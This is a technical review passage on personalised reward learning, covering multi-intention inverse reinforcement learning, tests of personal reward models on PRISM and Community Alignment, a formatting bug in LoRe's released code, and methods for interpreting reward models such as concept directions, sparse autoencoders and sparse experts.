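Another approach sorts demonstrations into clusters and fits one weight vector to each cluster. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels. Here the missing label is the cluster that each demonstration belongs to. The algorithm works as follows:

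1. Choose the number of clusters, and give each one random weights and a random share of the demonstrations.
2. For each demonstration and cluster, multiply together the probabilities that the cluster's reward gives to the demonstrated actions, then multiply by the cluster's share. Rescale the results so that each demonstration's memberships sum to one.
3. Set each cluster's share to its average membership.
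4. Refit each cluster's weights by IRL on all the demonstrations, counting each one in proportion to its membership.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a demonstration has three actions, to which one cluster gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying these gives the whole demonstration a probability of 0.504 under the first cluster and 0.12 under the second. If the clusters have equal shares, the demonstration belongs 81% to the first and 19% to the second. Long demonstrations are assigned almost entirely to one cluster. If one cluster makes each of 60 actions 10% more likely than another does, it makes the whole demonstration about 300 times as likely. An unlucky random start can therefore put demonstrations in the wrong cluster early on, and later rounds may not move them.

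For a new demonstrator, the algorithm computes the probability of each cluster and averages the clusters' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. The clusters represent intentions, which may not correspond to people. For example, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues describe a driver who goes carefully to the shop one day and rushes to a meeting the next.

The number of clusters is hard to know in advance. A year later, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the data influence it. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes a cluster for each demonstration, choosing an existing cluster with probability proportional to its size and a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. With α = 1 and nine other demonstrations in clusters of six and three, the probabilities are 60% and 30% for the existing clusters and 10% for a new one.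 The algorithm always accepts the proposal if the proposed cluster's reward explains the demonstration better than the current one, and otherwise accepts it some of the time.

Choi and Kim compared the methods on simulated highway driving by three artificial drivers, using six shared features for collisions, lanes and speeds. The table shows how much reward each driver would lose by following the learned policy instead of their own best one.

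| Method | Average loss on the original demonstrations | Clusters found | Loss on a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each demonstration | 0.52 | none | 0.41 |
| EM with up to three clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM with up to six clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when the maximum number of clusters was set to the true number of drivers. It found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it must often have merged drivers with different rewards, and its loss was almost nine times that of learning without any sharing. Allowing more clusters than drivers prevented most of this extra loss. Clustering also needs enough data to be worthwhile, since in a small grid world neither clustering method beat separate learning when there were few demonstrations for each reward.

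*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) replaces EM's random start by grouping the demonstrations by their feature totals. This takes little compute because it requires no IRL. However, two people with the same reward can have different feature totals because they started in different places, so later rounds of EM still have to correct the groups.

Real demonstrations rarely come with a true reward to check the learned one against. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2017) applied maximum-entropy IRL to 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum, using the same features for everyone but fitting separate weights for adults and children. The weight on exhibits about death was 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children, a difference the paper attributes to children's curiosity about frightening things.

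That interpretation does not account for the fact that adding the same number to all the topic weights would not change the model's predictions of which exhibits a visitor would choose, because every exhibit had exactly one of eight topics. Children's weights were higher on seven of the eight topics. When weights are measured relative to each group's average across topics, the gap between children and adults shrinks from 0.51 to 0.15 for death and from 0.98 to 0.62 for architecture, which adults seemed to avoid. The architecture gap is therefore better evidence of a difference in taste. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and give no margins of error.

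### Features that matter to one person

Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot could also conclude that the person likes upright cups or curved paths, since the demonstration shows these too. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone crosses a grid by one of many shortest routes without stepping in a puddle. Their algorithm searches for the reward that makes this route most likely, so it infers that the person avoided the puddles on purpose, even though they may have done so by chance.

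More demonstrations help if they vary. Suppose each irrelevant feature has a one in four chance of fitting any given demonstration by accident. Out of 20 irrelevant features, about one would still fit after two demonstrations. When a neural network learns its own features, there are many more candidates. Out of a million, about 3,900 would still fit after four demonstrations, and about one after ten. If the person always carries the cup upright, more demonstrations of moving it around a laptop won't show whether they care about keeping it upright.

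When people share features, other people's demonstrations can help narrow down the candidate explanations. If many people tilt the cup freely but keep it away from the laptop, distance is the more plausible explanation. Other people's demonstrations can't help with a concern that only Ben has, so he has to demonstrate it in situations where it conflicts with other explanations, or teach the robot the feature directly.

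Pooling demonstrations from people whose rewards differ also removes the guarantee that two demonstrators are enough to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that, for two suitably different demonstrators, at most one reward fits both, up to a constant. If one does fit, their theorem doesn't guarantee that it is either demonstrator's actual reward.

Suppose Ana is indifferent between the library and the café, while Ben likes the library only because it is easy to book. Ana still books the library 50% of the time and Ben 73%. An analyst who assumes they share a reward will again conclude that d is 2 and c is 0, which is wrong for both. This reward predicts that Ben would book the library half the time if he stopped thinking ahead, but he would still book it 73% of the time. It also predicts that Ana would book it 73% of the time if she became as patient as Ben, but her bookings would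 not change.

Larger environments offer more chances to notice the mistake. Two places and two bookings give four equations, of which three determine the reward and one checks it. Ana and Ben pass this check because neither one's bookings depend on where they are. A grid with 100 squares and four actions gives 400 equations, of which 199 determine the reward and 201 check it. Two people with different rewards would be unlikely to pass all 201 checks. With limited data, however, the equations never hold exactly, and an algorithm that returns only the best common reward will not show whether the misfit comes from noise or from a real difference between people. Wrong discount factors can also cause a misfit, and Yao and colleagues leave the case where both rewards and horizons differ to future work.

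Researchers can avoid pooling by observing the same person in more than one environment. Rolland and colleagues note that their results also apply to a single demonstrator who adapts as the surroundings change. If the café started turning away half the people who had booked, researchers could use Ben's new choices to separate how much he likes the library from how easy it is to book, without assuming anything about Ana.

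## What tests on real people's preferences show

Researchers have mostly tested personalized rewards on simulated users, where the gains have been largest. Tests on real people have found small gains or none.

| Method | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | users defined by 13 properties; sets of 8 and 10 reward models | none |
| PReF | users played by a language model | 28 volunteers |
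| LoRe | mixtures of ten reward models | 40 annotators of Reddit summaries; 1,286 PRISM participants |
| P-ShareLoRA | none | 5 annotators of Reddit summaries |
| Meta Reward Modeling | none | 40 annotators of Reddit summaries; 1,287 PRISM participants |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 60 users with planted preferences | 1,029 PRISM participants; 200 Community Alignment participants |

### Why most users are simulated

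Some methods need data that few real datasets contain. To start, PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants did not do this, so Shenfeld and colleagues used simulation. Barreto and colleagues wanted to vary the number of raters and how much they disagreed, which is impossible with a fixed group of people.

Simulated users can also judge answers written after researchers collected the data. Bose and colleagues point out that nobody can ask a dataset's participants about a personalised model's new responses. A language model could judge in their place, but such judges have usually been trained on pooled preferences and tend to favour majority tastes.

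The drawback of simulating users is that researchers must decide in advance how the users differ, and they may choose a form that suits their method. Bose and colleagues ran one test on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models scored every response. They gave each simulated user ten non-negative weights that summed to one, and scored responses by the weighted sum of the ten models' scores, which is exactly the form that their method, LoRe, assumes. The test also paired only the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, which left out pairs with similar scores. In the most varied population, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices after nine answers from each, compared with 86.4% for a single shared reward. The shared reward probably did so well because the ten reward models mostly agree about which responses are very good or very bad.

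PReF's simulated PRISM users raise a similar problem. After five answers from each user, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for responses written with the participant's own instructions to the chatbot. But the judge was a language model that had read the participant's profile. The result therefore shows that PReF can recover the tastes a language model attributes to people, which may be more consistent than their actual tastes. Lee, Kweon and colleagues also used simulated users to obtain the 95.3% accuracy of Variational Reward Factorization, their method for representing each user with a Gaussian distribution.

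Reward models that stand in for groups of people are somewhat more realistic, because they were trained on human choices. Barreto and colleagues expected their method to have an even larger advantage with the individual people who made those choices, because averaging had smoothed out their differences. Tests of similar methods on real annotators give little support to this expectation.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

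For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and indicated which responses they preferred. Many of the conversations were about values. Because participants held their own conversations, the dataset doesn't show how two people judge the same pair of responses.

PRISM also contains little data on each person. Bose and colleagues removed participants with fewer than six conversations and used half of each remaining person's data for fitting, which left fewer than four comparisons per person on average. Eldagla and colleagues used the dataset's published split and had a median of 15 test comparisons per person, with a range of 8 to 32.

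Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants from five countries, some of whom made hundreds of comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues kept participants with at least 50 usable comparisons in English and sampled 200 of them to limit computation. The median was 225 comparisons per person.

Several studies also use a third dataset, in which annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Only 40 annotators made at least 50 comparisons, but those 40 averaged nearly 4,000 each. That is enough data to fit a large personal model, though only for a small group of people doing one narrow task.

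### Volunteers judging personalised answers

PReF's study is the only one in the table in which real people judged answers that a system had personalised for them. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT, mainly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used the responses to fit the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a revision of it selected for that volunteer. Volunteers did not know that the comparisons were split this way. They could choose neither answer, which counted as a tie.

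The personalised answers had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The paper's breakdown by participant mentions 25 people instead of 28. PReF had learned its features entirely from simulated users who differed in seven attributes, so the study gives some evidence that features learned from simulation can be useful for real people.

It does not show that the volunteers needed different answers from one another. If most scientists prefer concise, confident answers, answers selected with one shared set of weights might have won just as often. Showing volunteers some answers selected with another volunteer's weights would have tested this.

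The benefit also varied widely, with some volunteers almost always choosing the personalised answer and others close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of attributes may have missed what the nearly indifferent volunteers cared about.

### Predicting annotators' choices

P-ShareLoRA, which gives each user a personal factor in an adapter, predicted five annotators' preferences between Reddit summaries more accurately than Park and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 74.65% and 73.25%, respectively, with the language model Llama-3 8B, and 66.93% and 66.13% with the older GPT-J 6B. The choice of language model therefore mattered much more than the choice of method. With 6,190 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of a little over half a percentage point. The gains are plausible but small, and they come from annotators who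 had each supplied thousands of comparisons.

LoRe at first appeared to make much larger gains with far less data. Cai and colleagues later reran it alongside their own method, Meta Reward Modeling. The table shows accuracy for new users, who gave a few answers on PRISM and 50 on the Reddit data.

| Dataset | Shared reward, original paper | LoRe, original paper | Shared reward, rerun | LoRe, rerun |
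|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons per training user | 60.0% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per training user | 64.3% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 68.8% |

In the rerun, LoRe's ten-point advantage on PRISM became a disadvantage of about one point. On the Reddit data, LoRe did slightly better than in the original paper, but the shared reward improved much more. Most of the original advantage there may have come from a poorly trained baseline.

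Meta Reward Modeling did better than LoRe, but its advantage over a shared reward was also small. It predicted 65.2% of new users' choices on PRISM, compared with 64.2% for the shared reward. Some of this gain came from newer embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each response. It predicted 64.9% with the older embeddings that most other methods used. On the Reddit data, the gain with the older embeddings was 1.2 or 1.3 points.

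Even this gain may not come from adapting to individuals. Cai and colleagues tested three reduced versions of their method, but none used the common starting weights unchanged for new users, so the gain could come from a better shared reward rather than personalisation. They also found that two features were only slightly better than one. Since a personal weight on a single feature can only scale or reverse the reward, most of the accuracy must come from what users have in common.

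Cai and colleagues also report higher accuracy for the users each method predicts worst. For the worst tenth of new PRISM users, their method's accuracy was 37.9%, which is below chance. Bad luck could produce a similar figure, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model learned these people's preferences incorrectly. If a model were right 65% of the time for everybody and each person had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%.

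### The error in LoRe's preprocessing

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. When it prepared the pair for the language model, it added brackets, quotation marks and commas only to the rejected response. A model could therefore identify the preferred response in every pair from the added punctuation alone.

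On PRISM, testing on held-out data didn't expose the problem, because the held-out pairs contained the same formatting clue. Accuracy was about 98%, and all of LoRe's features converged on the direction that detected the formatting. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses in the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model that supplied the embeddings. They also discarded 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no valid rejected response.

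They corrected a second mistake. LoRe's code can keep its features close to the original reward model's weights, but it had loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer instead.

Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the formatting error had affected the published results. It is unclear how, because the published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%. The shared reward in the same test used the same embeddings and could have used the punctuation equally well, but it reached only 61% for new users. The published experiments may have used a different version of the code. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 71% figure should not count as evidence for personalisation.

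The error could have spread to later work. Cai and colleagues used the same datasets as LoRe and divided users the same way, but their results suggest that they avoided the problem. None of the methods they tested on PRISM scored above 66%, and the punctuation would have let almost any trained model score far higher. PReF and the reward-feature model appeared at about the same time as LoRe and used data their own researchers had prepared. P-ShareLoRA followed Park and colleagues' procedure for the Reddit data.

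### Removing the personal part

A comparison between a personal model and a separately trained shared model can mislead, because the two may differ in other ways. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues developed, avoids this problem by testing one trained model with and without its personal part. The reward for user u is

rᵤ(x) = (w̄ + δᵤ)·φ(x)

where w̄ is the part of the weights common to everybody and δᵤ is the user's deviation from it. Training fits the features, the common weights and all the deviations together. Separate penalties limit the size of the common reward and of the deviations, and the researchers chose the strength of each on validation data.

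After training, the researchers set every δᵤ to zero and measured how much held-out accuracy changed. For Ana and Ben, this would lower accuracy on responses A and B from 75% to 61%, because their common weights favour B and the model would predict that both users prefer it.

On Community Alignment, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.2 points between runs. The full model was about three points more accurate than the original reward model, which scored 64%, but the population direction accounted for the entire gain. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one participant predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to another participant chosen at random. In a separate fit, the population direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%.

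Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their penalty had suppressed real differences between users. They tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the deviations never helped. The deviations also didn't help for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. With a single feature, a user whose tastes were opposite to the majority's would have a negative weight, but only 13 of 1,000 fitted weights were negative.

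The researchers also tested how well the model adapts to new users. They trained it on 140 people, apparently from Community Alignment, then froze the features and common weights and fitted a deviation for each of 60 other people.

| Answers from each new user | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 63.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Population direction only | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
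| Population direction plus personal deviation | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% | 66.1% |

Adapting to a new user never beat using the population direction for that user. With only five or ten answers, when shared features should be most useful, adapting lowered accuracy by about one point, though results varied by a similar amount between runs.

### Planted preferences

A method might find no personal differences because it can't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on the 60 artificial users described earlier, who made 14,400 comparisons in total.

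| Reward used to predict the artificial users' choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 0.48 |
| One direction for everybody | 0.52 |
| The user's own fitted direction | 0.91 |
| The user's true direction | 1.00 |

The method clearly found the planted preferences. A user's own direction was far better than another user's, by an average of 0.40 over four runs. On the real datasets, that difference was about zero.

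However, this task was much easier than predicting real people's preferences. The artificial users never made mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs where a user had almost no preference. The users also made an average of 240 comparisons each, about as many as a typical person in the Community Alignment sample but far more than anyone in PRISM.

A second control used PRISM's own responses and only 15 comparisons per user. The researchers chose one direction in the embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and added an artificial one that made one group of users favour the direction and the other group oppose it. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the artificial preference to 0.83 with it. A personal direction scored 0.88, compared with 0.57 for a single direction shared by both groups.

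The artificial preference was very strong, however. It was half as large as a typical difference between two responses, measured across all 4,096 dimensions of the embedding. If that typical difference were spread evenly over the dimensions, only about one sixty-fourth of its length would lie along any one direction, so the artificial preference would be about 32 times as large as the ordinary difference in its direction. The control shows that 15 comparisons are enough to detect a large division between two groups, but real differences in taste may be much subtler. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not rule out weaker preferences.

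### Too few comparisons

A shortage of data could explain the result on PRISM. With about 15 noisy answers from each person, a model can hardly estimate eight weights, let alone identify which features people disagree about.

Too little data per person is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment. Two hundred answers should be enough to fit a person's eight weights, and even the people with the most data gained nothing. But the model also had to learn the features themselves. Computing eight features from 4,096 numbers involves 32,768 unknowns, and the 200 participants supplied roughly 27,000 training comparisons. The population direction has only 4,096 unknowns and draws on everybody's answers, so a model could learn it well and still miss the features that distinguish people.

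More participants would help with this, and Eldagla and colleagues fit a larger model to data from 941 people with at least 100 comparisons each. The directions fitted for individuals were still very similar to the population direction. They found no personal component that reappeared when they trained on different parts of the data.

### Missing features in the embeddings

The embeddings might instead lack the information needed to tell people apart. They came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, which Eldagla and colleagues kept frozen. Barreto and colleagues' simulations suggest that such training does little to make a model represent qualities that some people like and others dislike.

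The planted preferences cannot test this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues defined each artificial user's taste as a direction in the embeddings. The embeddings therefore had to contain everything these users cared about. Ben, however, may like a kind of joke that the reward model does not represent.

Other methods give mixed evidence on whether frozen embeddings are the problem. P-ShareLoRA changes how the network processes text, and it predicted its five annotators' choices better than a single adapter did. That result would fit the explanation, but those annotators also supplied far more data. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe, in which a language model reads a user's earlier choices, writes a description of that person and uses it to judge new responses. It doesn't depend on the frozen embeddings, yet its best version reached only 64.5% for new users, compared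 with 64.2% for the shared reward.

A more direct test would be to train the whole network on Community Alignment with each person's label attached, then remove the personal weights as Eldagla and colleagues did. If accuracy then fell, the frozen embeddings would probably explain their null result.

### Little stable disagreement

People may also disagree less consistently than proponents of personal rewards assume. The population direction fails to predict about a third of choices in the Community Alignment dataset. Some of those choices may reflect personal taste, but others may be careless, nearly random because the responses were equally good, or based on a shared preference the model has not learned.

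Asking people the same questions twice would help separate these explanations. If Ana and Ben each judged A and B twice, they would agree with their own earlier answer 65% of the time on average, but with each other only 40% of the time. If both were noisy but had the same underlying preference, the two rates would be equal. This test needs no reward model, so neither missing features nor poor training could affect it. However, it requires several people to judge the same pairs more than once, which PRISM's design does not allow.

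People's preferences may also differ in ways that their prompts already reveal. Because the embeddings represent the prompt as well as the response, a shared reward can learn to favour responses that match the user's style. If Ben writes formally and prefers formal replies, that reward would predict his choices correctly without weights specific to him. A personal deviation would help only when his prompt did not reveal what he wanted, and ordinary held-out comparisons may contain few such cases. Asking people to compare responses to prompts that others wrote would show whether their tastes still differed.

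## Reading the learned features and weights

Splitting a reward into features and weights could be useful even when it doesn't improve predictions, because people might be able to interpret the result. A developer may want to know what a feature measures, what one user values, or how two users differ.

Named, shared features are best for comparing users. If everyone's reward uses brevity and formality, Ana's weight of 2 on brevity and Ben's weight of −1 show that they disagree about length. If features are instead written for each user, Ben's reward might have a weight on jokes while Ana's has none to compare it with. But a rubric written for Ben may describe him better, since it can include things that matter to nobody else.

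### Labelling a feature from its extreme responses

Looking at the responses that score highest and lowest on a learned feature can show what it measures. Shenfeld and colleagues gave both groups to GPT-4, asked which property best separated them, and had it shorten the answer to the form "X vs. Y". The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which match two of the seven attributes used to create the data. This suggests that PReF learned something real, but the test was easy because a language model had written the responses to show contrasting traits, which made the extremes unusually distinct. The researchers also don't report checking the labels on new responses.

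They were right not to label PReF's raw features. Comparisons determine the features only up to an invertible matrix, so one run might produce brevity and formality, and another their sum and difference. GPT-4 could label all four correctly, but the labels would depend on the training run rather than identify separate things that users care about. Eldagla and colleagues warn that multiplying the features by such a matrix can change how closely a single feature resembles a named concept.

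Shenfeld and colleagues instead labelled principal components, the directions in which the responses' feature values vary most. Rotating the features doesn't change these components, but stretching a feature does. For example, if brevity and formality vary equally and independently, neither is the leading component. If training doubles the brevity feature and halves every user's weight on it, brevity becomes the leading component, although no user's reward changes. A component can also be large because the responses differ along it, even if users hardly disagree about it.

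It is safer to interpret quantities that don't depend on how training expressed the features, such as Ben's total reward, the population direction, and the difference between Ana's and Ben's rewards for the same pair. A developer could show a language model the responses that Ben's total reward ranks highest and lowest, or the pairs on which his and Ana's rewards differ most.

### Plotting a personal feature

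A developer can plot a feature that has only a few inputs. Katz and colleagues plotted the driving features they had learned from individual users. Each network had four inputs, so a plot could vary one or two while holding the others fixed. In a plot against heading, user 1's feature fell quickly to its minimum on either side of straight ahead, whereas the hand-coded heading feature penalised driving backwards more than driving sideways.

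A plot of one feature can mislead, however. Some users' learned features favoured turning right, but a large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this trend. Anyone who looked only at the learned feature would conclude that these drivers wanted to turn right. Plotting the total reward avoids this mistake, though it still covers only one slice of the possible situations. Rewards for text are harder to plot because text has no short list of inputs to vary.

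### Comparing a reward with named concepts

Reward Basis Decomposition expresses the population direction as 4,096 weights, one for each number in a response's embedding. Researchers interpret such weights by comparing them with concept directions. To find the direction for a concept such as confidence, they have a language model write pairs of responses that differ in that quality, then subtract the average embedding of the unconfident responses from that of the confident ones. They compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

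In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared six concepts with the rewards of two existing models. For the Skywork model, the cosine for agreement was 0.34, and adding the agreement direction to the model's internal state raised the reward by about 1.0. For ArmoRM, no cosine exceeded 0.08, and the effects on the reward were about a hundredth as large. ArmoRM combines scores for several qualities using weights that depend on the prompt, which may be why no single direction describes its reward well.

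Nadaf takes Skywork's linear response to the added direction as strong evidence that the model represents agreement this way. But the effect divided by the cosine is 2.9 for both agreement and hedging. A plain weighted sum would also give the same ratio for any directions of equal length, so the second measurement may add little to the first.

Eldagla and colleagues compared 11 concepts with a population direction fitted to 941 Community Alignment participants. Seven had larger cosines than expected by chance, based on 10,000 random directions. The table also shows the cosines after they removed the part of the population direction that matched the original reward model. The last column compares concept directions that two language models made from the same instructions.

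| Concept | Cosine with population direction | After removing the original model's part | Cosine between the two models' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.76 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.051 | not tested |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.93 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.25 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.023 | not tested |

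All these cosines are small. Even confidence accounts for only 0.6% of the population direction's squared length. The 11 concept directions overlap so much that they amount to about three and a half independent ones, so the seven findings in the table are not separate. Response length doesn't explain the results, since word count predicted only 50.8% of choices.

After the removal, the first five concepts in the table still exceeded chance, and each of the seven cosines kept at least 64% of its size. These results suggest that the population direction did not inherit most of its alignment from the original reward model, although Eldagla and colleagues conclude that it did.

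More seriously, a concept direction depends on which model wrote the examples. The cosine between the two models' versions averaged 0.67 over six concepts, including 0.95 for creativity. For repetition, the two versions pointed in partly opposite directions, although both sets of examples looked correct. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 or more. When the researchers used the second model's directions to interpret the population direction, diversity no longer exceeded chance.

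Two versions of "confidence" with a cosine of 0.76 between them can still have very different cosines with the same reward. If a reward has a cosine of 0.077 with one version, its cosine with the other could geometrically be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.71. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the examples, or averaging the concept direction over several models.

### Similar scores from different directions

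The cosine between two weight vectors can also be a poor measure of how similarly their rewards behave. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that varies between −10 and 10 and another that varies independently between −0.1 and 0.1. Weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the first number accounts for most of the variation in both.

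Eldagla and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They split the 941 participants in half and fitted a population direction to each half. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but scores from the two directions correlated at 0.92, and both directions predicted choices about equally well. The population direction was also almost at right angles to the original reward model's direction, with cosines of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment, yet their scores correlated at 0.63 and 0.75. The population direction is therefore safer to report as a ranking of responses than as a list of weights.

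Good predictions also do not guarantee a correct account of an individual. In several tests with artificial users, Eldagla and colleagues found that about half the time, a user's fitted direction was closer to another user's true direction than to that user's own.

### Sparse autoencoders

Comparing a reward with named concepts can only find concepts that somebody thought to include. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that builds its own list. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes the standard version, which turns an embedding x into a much longer list f, almost all of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

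f = g(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + b′

The function g is simple and non-linear. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the constants b and b′ to minimise the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on nonzero entries in f. Researchers hope that each entry will then respond to one recognisable thing, such as an apology or a bulleted list. They label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

The reward w·x is approximately a constant plus a contribution from each active entry. Entry i contributes fᵢ × (w·dᵢ), its strength times its weight, where dᵢ is the column of D for that entry. For example, if a response contains a list, with strength 2 and weight 0.3, and an apology, with strength 1 and weight −0.5, together they contribute 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also affect the reward, but it has no label.

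Eldagla and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 entries on PRISM responses. They compared the 50 entries most closely aligned with the population direction to the 50 most closely aligned with the original reward model. The two lists shared only one entry for PRISM and two for Community Alignment. They take this as evidence that the population direction is new, but the two directions still rank responses similarly, and readers can't tell from the overlap what either direction rewards.

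*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model, SARM, directly on the features of a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4o labelled these features based on the texts that activated them. One feature responded to structured analysis, such as calculations and programming, and another to ethical topics, such as privacy and respect.

Autoencoders are ambiguous in much the same way as shared features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, only 30% of 131,000 entries were common to different runs. The kind Eldagla and colleagues used, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, was especially unstable.

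Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the entries that reappeared across runs carried most of the useful information. In artificial data, different runs could recover the same span but divide it into different entries. A label is therefore more credible if a similar entry reappears when the developer retrains the autoencoder.

### Sparse reward experts

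Instead of interpreting a finished model, developers can train one to be easier to read. A mixture-of-experts reward model has several scoring functions, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt c:

r(x, c) = Σₖ πₖ(c)·rₖ(x, c)

The routing weights πₖ(c) are non-negative and sum to one. Each expert is a learned feature, and its weight depends on the prompt instead of the user.

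Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that ordinary training spreads the weight almost evenly over experts that behave alike. They added three penalties to encourage the model to:

- use only a few experts for each prompt;
- use all the experts across the whole dataset;
- make the experts' reward gaps uncorrelated.

They tested this on Reddit questions from four categories, without giving the model the category labels. Of the 50 prompts with the highest routing weight for each expert, 84.8% belonged to the expert's main category when the model was trained with the penalties, compared with 60.8% under ordinary training. This measure can mislead by itself, because the highest figure across 27 combinations of penalty strengths, 92%, came from a model that sent nearly every prompt to the same expert.

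The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Training data | Single reward | Ordinary experts | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit questions | 70.7 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| Preference-700K | 83.5 | 84.8 | 83.8 |
| Preference-700K, different base model | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| LMArena | 64.6 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

Sparse experts were at most 2.7 points less accurate than ordinary experts, and no less accurate with the second base model. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss on Reddit questions to the router, which often failed to give the best expert the most weight. On Preference-700K, a large collection of preference data, sparse experts lost much less accuracy than SARM, which scored only 75.7%.

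Separated experts may also be easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues froze the experts and refitted the router to 50 examples of a preference for one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy over seven qualities rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while ordinary experts gained 9.6 points. On simulated individual users, the gain was only 2.5 points, though ordinary experts lost accuracy. These results suggest that separating the experts can help personalisation, but the researchers did not test this on real people.

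Each expert's label described the prompts it received. The expert labelled "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" was 32 points more accurate on its own prompts than the average expert. Other labels were less useful. Three experts handled requests for advice and had almost the same routing pattern. Another expert tended to get lower routing weights on prompts that matched its label. Even a correct label shows only when the model uses an expert, not which responses the expert favours, so an expert on mathematics could favour short proofs or long explanations.

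In a follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each expert using the pairs of responses to which it contributed most. An expert's contribution is its routing weight multiplied by its reward gap. An expert with a weight of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1 contributes 0.09. Another with a weight of 0.3 and a gap of 2 contributes 0.6, so it has much more influence on the choice despite its lower weight.

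The researchers also applied the sparsity, balance and diversity penalties to these contributions. On Reddit data, the correlation between an expert's behaviour and an automatic judge's reading of its label rose from 0.34 to 0.42, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.6%.

On the pairs where the expert contributed most, it agreed with the full model 93% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers selected examples by routing weight in the earlier model. The higher agreement is partly circular, because an expert that contributes a large share of a total will usually agree with it. Removing the expert changed the model's choice on only 7% of these pairs, so a good label for one expert rarely explains a decision by itself.

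### Concept bottlenecks

A reward model with a concept bottleneck computes the reward from scores for named qualities. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten, including helpfulness, verbosity, honesty and readability. One network scores a response on each quality, another sets the weights from the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by judging which of two responses was better on each quality.

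Because labels are expensive, the method collects those predicted to reduce the model's uncertainty most. The concept scores became accurate faster than with randomly chosen labels, but accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

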